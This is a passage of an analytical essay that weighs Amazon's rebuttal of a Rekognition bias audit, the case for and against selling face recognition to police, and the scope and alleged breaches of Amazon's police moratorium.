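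The use of legacy algorithms remains a risk across the industry, and Grother still listed it as one in a 2026 presentation on NIST's tests. In any case, a later update does not make an earlier measurement wrong. Police were already Rekognition customers in August 2018, and Amazon had not published error rates by skin type that would have warned them or other customers about the problem.

### Amazon's own tests

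Wood cited two tests in Amazon's defence. In the first, Amazon ran the updated gender classifier on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six groups: South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. It found "no significant difference" in accuracy across ethnicities.

The signatories objected that ethnicity is a social category and cannot stand in for skin type, and they called Wood's failure to recognise the distinction "disconcerting". They were right that the two tests measured different things, since people Amazon labelled South Asian or Hispanic can have very light or very dark skin. But this distinction probably cannot explain the whole disagreement. If Rekognition had still mislabelled darker-skinned women at the audit's rate, a sample of 1,000 African American women should have contained many errors. The experiments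 at IBM and AWS also suggest that skin tone alone was not the main cause of the errors, which makes ethnicity a more reasonable way to divide a test set than the signatories implied.

The bigger problem is how little Amazon disclosed about the test. Wood gave no error rates, did not say where the photographs came from and did not break the groups down by skin type. Buolamwini similarly objected that nobody could assess whether the dataset was biased without knowing its make-up. It is also unclear whether Amazon compared women with women across the six groups or combined the sexes, and whether it discarded answers below 99% confidence. If it did discard them, the result could hide a large difference in how often each group went unlabelled. The test is some evidence that the November update helped, but weaker evidence than an audit that published its method and error rates.

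In its second test, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with MegaFace, a research dataset of one million images, and found no false positives at the 99% threshold. Because this tested face matching, it could not contradict the audit's findings on gender classification. It suggests that false matches were rare under those conditions, whereas the ACLU had found 28 at an 80% threshold.

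However, Wood did not report how often Rekognition missed a true match. A system that rejected every pair of faces would also have no false positives. NIST measures both kinds of error because raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed matches.

The number of searches also matters, and Wood did not give it. If Amazon used about as many portraits as the audit, 1,270, then finding no false positives is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 420 searches. For the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, the limit would be about one in 90. The mix of people in the million images also affects the result, because false matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and similar origin. A dataset with few African women would give Rekognition few chances to confuse one with another. For this reason, NIST compares photographs of people of the same sex,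 age group and region when it measures false matches in one-to-one tests.

Amazon has since published a better test. iBeta, a NIST-accredited laboratory, tested Rekognition's face matching on six groups defined by skin tone and gender. AWS reports that, at a threshold of 95, Rekognition recognised at least 99.97185% of true matches and correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs of different people in every group. These results are very good, and they cover both measures, whereas the earlier test covered only one.

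iBeta's results still leave some doubt about searches of large databases. The worst group's false match rate could be as high as 1.2 in a million. At that rate, comparing one person with 350,000 others would produce a false match in roughly one search in three. This is a rough upper estimate, because it applies the worst group's rate to every comparison, and NIST warns that some systems do not search by making separate comparisons. But iBeta used sharp, well-lit photographs, while police often have only a blurred still from a camera. AWS also published only the lowest score of each kind, so nobody can calculate the gap between the best and worst groups.

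### Access to the data

Writing for AWS in February 2019, Punke said that groups testing Rekognition, which he did not name, had "refused to make their training data and testing parameters publicly available". The mention of training data makes little sense if he meant the audit, because Raji and Buolamwini did not train anything. They needed only a test set (the PPB) and Amazon's public API.

The signatories answered that the data were available under licence through the *Gender Shades* project's website. They added that companies unable to license the photographs, such as IBM and Microsoft, had followed the paper's instructions and obtained comparable results.

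The signatories were describing the PPB's availability in spring 2019. Their account is therefore consistent with Raji and Buolamwini's statement that nobody had shared it publicly or with any company before the August 2018 retest. There was good reason to withhold the photographs until then, because a company that had them could have tuned its system to pass. Punke's objection still had some merit. If the licence terms excluded IBM and Microsoft, they may have excluded Amazon too, in which case "available" overstated the access Amazon had.

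Wood's complaint about testing parameters is harder to defend. He wrote that the auditors had not shared the confidence levels they used, but ITIF, which was defending Amazon, could tell from the study that they had used no threshold.

Amazon's failure to reproduce the results is weak evidence against them, because the tests Wood described did not repeat the audit. One used a newer version of Rekognition on different people, and the other tested face matching. A proper replication would have run the August 2018 version on portraits from the same six parliaments and accepted every label it returned. After the update, probably only Amazon could still do this. Wood did not say that Amazon had tried, and he published neither the 12,000 images nor the error rates from Amazon's test.

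## Whether Amazon should sell face recognition to police, and what it did

The signatories' demand about police sales did not rest on the audit alone. BGR quotes their further objection that "such legislation and safeguards are not in place" to protect civil liberties. That reason would stand even if Rekognition were equally accurate for everyone. Computerworld quotes a similar request, that Amazon question whether police should "currently" use its products. Combined with the evidence of bias, the argument runs roughly as follows:

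1. Rekognition makes more errors on some groups than on others.
2. Police may misread its answers or trust them too much (automation bias).
3. No law or required standard prevents police from using it in ways that infringe civil liberties.
4. Until one does, Amazon should not sell it to them.

The signatories had good evidence that police might misuse the results. Biometric Update reports that they cited the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which had admitted not following Amazon's advice on thresholds. Their evidence of unequal errors came from gender classification, so it only suggested that face matching might have the same problem.

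The claim about the law was too strong. In his post for AWS, Punke pointed out that existing law already applied to face recognition, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and arrests. But neither sets an accuracy standard, and victims can usually use them only after they have been harmed. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a false match and held him for thirty hours. He settled his civil rights suit in 2024, according to Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit*.

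### Amazon's case for selling to police

Punke wanted legislation too, and proposed five guidelines for it:

1. Users of face recognition must obey the law, including civil rights law.
2. Police must have a person review a match before they interview or detain anyone.
3. Police should use a 99% threshold for identification and treat a match as only one element of an investigation.
4. Police should publish regular reports on how they use the technology.
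5. Visible notices should tell people when video surveillance in public or commercial places includes face recognition.

These guidelines overlap a good deal with the signatories' position. The two sides disagreed mainly about what Amazon should do before lawmakers acted. The only guideline Punke described as already binding on customers was the duty to obey the law, which AWS's acceptable use policy required. He wanted Amazon to keep selling in the meantime, and argued that "new technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse".

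That is a sensible general rule, since people can misuse almost any tool. But the signatories were asking for much less than a ban on the technology. They wanted one company to stop selling one product to customers with the power to arrest people. Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on what benefits would be lost. Punke mentioned reuniting children with their families and preventing human trafficking, but gave no figures for what police had achieved with Rekognition.

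His better argument was that face recognition, used correctly, improves accuracy and removes bias compared with manual methods. Amazon similarly told the press, according to Biometric Update, that officers in Washington County had previously done the same work more slowly and less accurately. The comparison is fair, since officers paging through mugshots do make mistakes, but Amazon did not publish evidence for it. Making searches easier can also bring more people under suspicion. If software halves the rate of wrong identifications per search but police run ten times as many searches, they will wrongly identify five times as many people.

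Punke also wrote that in more than two years Amazon had "not received a single report of misuse by law enforcement". This may well be true, but it is weak evidence that police were using Rekognition well, because it is unclear who would have reported misuse. A police force is unlikely to report itself, and a suspect can't complain about a search that nobody has disclosed. In its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, AWS asks anyone who suspects abuse to report it and promises to investigate, so it relies on other people to detect abuse. Amazon also took a narrow view of misuse, since it accepted police searches that didn't use the 99% threshold.

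Human review, which the sheriff's analyst Adzima relied on when he spoke to O'Brien, is limited because reviewers see only the faces the software returns. Suppose it returns a convincing but innocent lookalike in 1% of searches for one group and 5% for another, and deputies reject nine in ten of them. They would then pursue an innocent person in 0.1% of searches for the first group and 0.5% for the second. Review would greatly reduce the errors for both groups, but the second would still face five times the risk. To close the gap, deputies would have to know which group had more errors and be more sceptical of its matches.

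Wrongful arrests also show that reviewers miss false matches. Williams's arrest was the first to become public. By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years had been linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reported that the Innocence Project and the ACLU had taken up the case of Jason Killinger, who was arrested after a casino's system matched his face. These cases do not give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the searches police ran. They are evidence about human review in general rather than about Rekognition.

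Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had already argued that a ban on all government use, which was broader than what the signatories wanted, risked being "cruel in its humanitarian effect". He mentioned the diagnosis of rare diseases and a search by New Delhi police for 5,000 missing children. Only the police search counts against the letter, which concerned law enforcement alone, and local reports and Delhi's High Court had questioned how well that project worked. An exception for missing persons would meet the objection, and Amazon later adopted one.

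### Accurate systems and abuse

The auditor Buolamwini warned in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019) that customers could abuse Amazon's services "regardless of accuracy". That January, a coalition letter to Amazon on the website of Human Rights Watch (2019) warned that people would have to fear government surveillance when they attended a protest or gathered outside a place of worship.

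Arguments about error rates do not address this danger, because Amazon can answer them by fixing the errors. A more accurate system would implicate fewer innocent people, but it would also be better at identifying everyone in a crowd.

The argument that laws were missing is stronger, because legislation could restrict surveillance as well as set accuracy standards. At the House hearing *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* on 22 May 2019, Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until it had put suitable regulation in place. She wanted the rules to cover facial analysis too, because police could use software that estimates skin type or race to profile people.

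### From the letter to the moratorium

Amazon replied to the letter by defending Rekognition's accuracy, but it did not offer to limit sales to police. Metz and Singer reported the company's existing position that it had received no reports of misuse and that its acceptable use policy already barred customers from breaking the law.

Some Amazon shareholders saw "little evidence" that the company was guarding against racial profiling and surveillance, and asked the board for a conditional halt to government sales of Rekognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon shareholders demand halt in sales of image recognition tech*. In May 2019 shareholders voted down that proposal and another for an independent study of the technology.

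Amazon tightened its rules in early 2020. It later told shareholders that it had consulted police customers and civil society groups, then revised its legal terms to require certain disclosures and practices from law enforcement. But it still supported sales to police, which Andy Jassy, then chief executive of AWS, defended that February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

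On 10 June 2020, amid nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition technology. The company said it hoped this "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). It continued to supply organisations that used Rekognition to find missing children and trafficking victims.

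Two days earlier, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had written to Congress that the company was withdrawing from face recognition. Bosch, in *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year*, links the decision to IBM's objections to mass surveillance and racial profiling. Microsoft also restricted police sales that month. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that all three companies imposed one-year moratoriums, but IBM had said it would stop selling the technology for the foreseeable future.

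The letter probably had little direct effect on Amazon's decision. The company had resisted the demand for 14 months and was defending police sales four months before the moratorium, but it changed course within weeks of Floyd's death. Its announcement mentioned Congress but not bias or the researchers. According to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, Amazon had never conceded that Rekognition was racially biased. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU said Amazon had taken two years to get to this point, a period that began with the ACLU's 2018 disclosures.

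The letter deserves some indirect credit for Amazon's moratorium. ACLU of Northern California called it a "uniquely authoritative voice" among existing critics, and Buolamwini cited it in her testimony to Congress seven weeks after it appeared. It gave campaigners and legislators expert support they could still use when the protests began. The moratorium also resembled the letter's demand, since Amazon linked it to future legislation. But Punke had called for legislation before the letter, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the letter influenced Amazon.

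Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, an advocacy group, called the one-year moratorium a "public relations stunt" and predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving Rekognition and lobbying for weak rules. In May 2021, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely without explanation. That same month, campaigners seeking a ban on police use wrote in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Open Letter to Amazon* that more than a dozen cities had banned face recognition.

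### What the moratorium covers

Under the service terms that AWS updated on 11 May 2026, the moratorium applies only when police departments use Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations. It does not apply when they use the feature to help identify or locate missing persons, and it does not stop them from using Rekognition to find weapons in pictures, read number plates or analyse faces. The gender labels that Raji and Buolamwini tested are part of face analysis, so the moratorium does not cover them.

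AWS does not define "police departments" in these terms. It does define a "Law Enforcement Agency", as a government entity whose primary purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. Agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations must follow these rules:

- An appropriately trained person must independently examine the evidence before the agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties.
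- The agency must train the staff who use the system for such decisions.
- It needs independent review, such as a warrant, before sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm.
- It must tell the public how it uses face recognition and what safeguards it has.

These rules would have no present use if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency. AWS may intend to let some agencies other than police departments compare faces in criminal investigations, or it may be keeping the rules for when the moratorium ends. It has made Punke's guidelines on human review and public disclosure contractual duties, but not the 99% threshold, since its rules for law enforcement set no minimum score.

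AWS refers agencies to a Justice Department policy template, rather than a federal face recognition law, for examples of training and disclosure. This and the continuing moratorium suggest that Congress had still not passed the rules Amazon said in 2020 it was waiting for.

### Disputes over the FBI, British police and St. Louis

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department inventory of AI projects. The FBI was using it in Project Tyr, which was meant to identify images containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach of the moratorium. Amazon's point is fair, because software can find a gun in a photograph without comparing faces. But Computer Weekly had asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, and whether Amazon had restricted the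 FBI's access to facial functions. Amazon did not answer either question in its quoted reply, and the FBI declined to comment.

Amazon also told Computer Weekly that the moratorium had applied to face comparison in criminal investigations since June 2020. Its original announcement was broader, referring to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the service terms and found that the 24 June 2020 copy did not mention a moratorium, while the 26 June copy included one limited to criminal investigations. So the contract restriction was narrower from the start than the public could have expected, given the announcement.

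Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, alleged a more direct breach, that Amazon had sold Rekognition to British police despite the moratorium. According to documents from his case, described in Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, the UK's Police National Database had used it on millions of mugshots. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and AWS denied the breach. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon firm*, the Financial Times also reported that British police kept using Rekognition after the moratorium was announced. If they used it to compare faces in criminal investigations, that would conflict with the moratorium's current terms, which restrict use as well as new sales and have no exception for other countries.

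Forrest's case is unlikely to settle whether British police had used Rekognition, because it concerns his dismissal in 2023, which Amazon attributes to gross misconduct. A tribunal struck out his claims, but on 10 June 2025 he won his appeal on a procedural point in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr Charlie Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL UK Branch* (2025). Cloisters' *EAT sets key precedents on striking out for non-compliance* explains that the original tribunal should first have considered whether a fair trial was still possible.

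In August 2026 AWS became a defendant in Christopher Gatlin's lawsuit over his arrest. Gatlin alleges that St. Louis police misidentified him by using Rekognition on a grainy, distant image of a masked suspect. ID Tech Wire's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) says that he spent about two years in jail, while The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* says 17 months. AWS responds that its terms prohibit police use for criminal investigations. This defence depends partly on the date of the search, because AWS added the prohibition only in June 2020. If police used Rekognition after that, the prohibition failed to stop them. Punke wrote in 2019 that customers were responsible for using the service lawfully. Gatlin is suing AWS for product liability and wants the court to hold the supplier responsible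 too.
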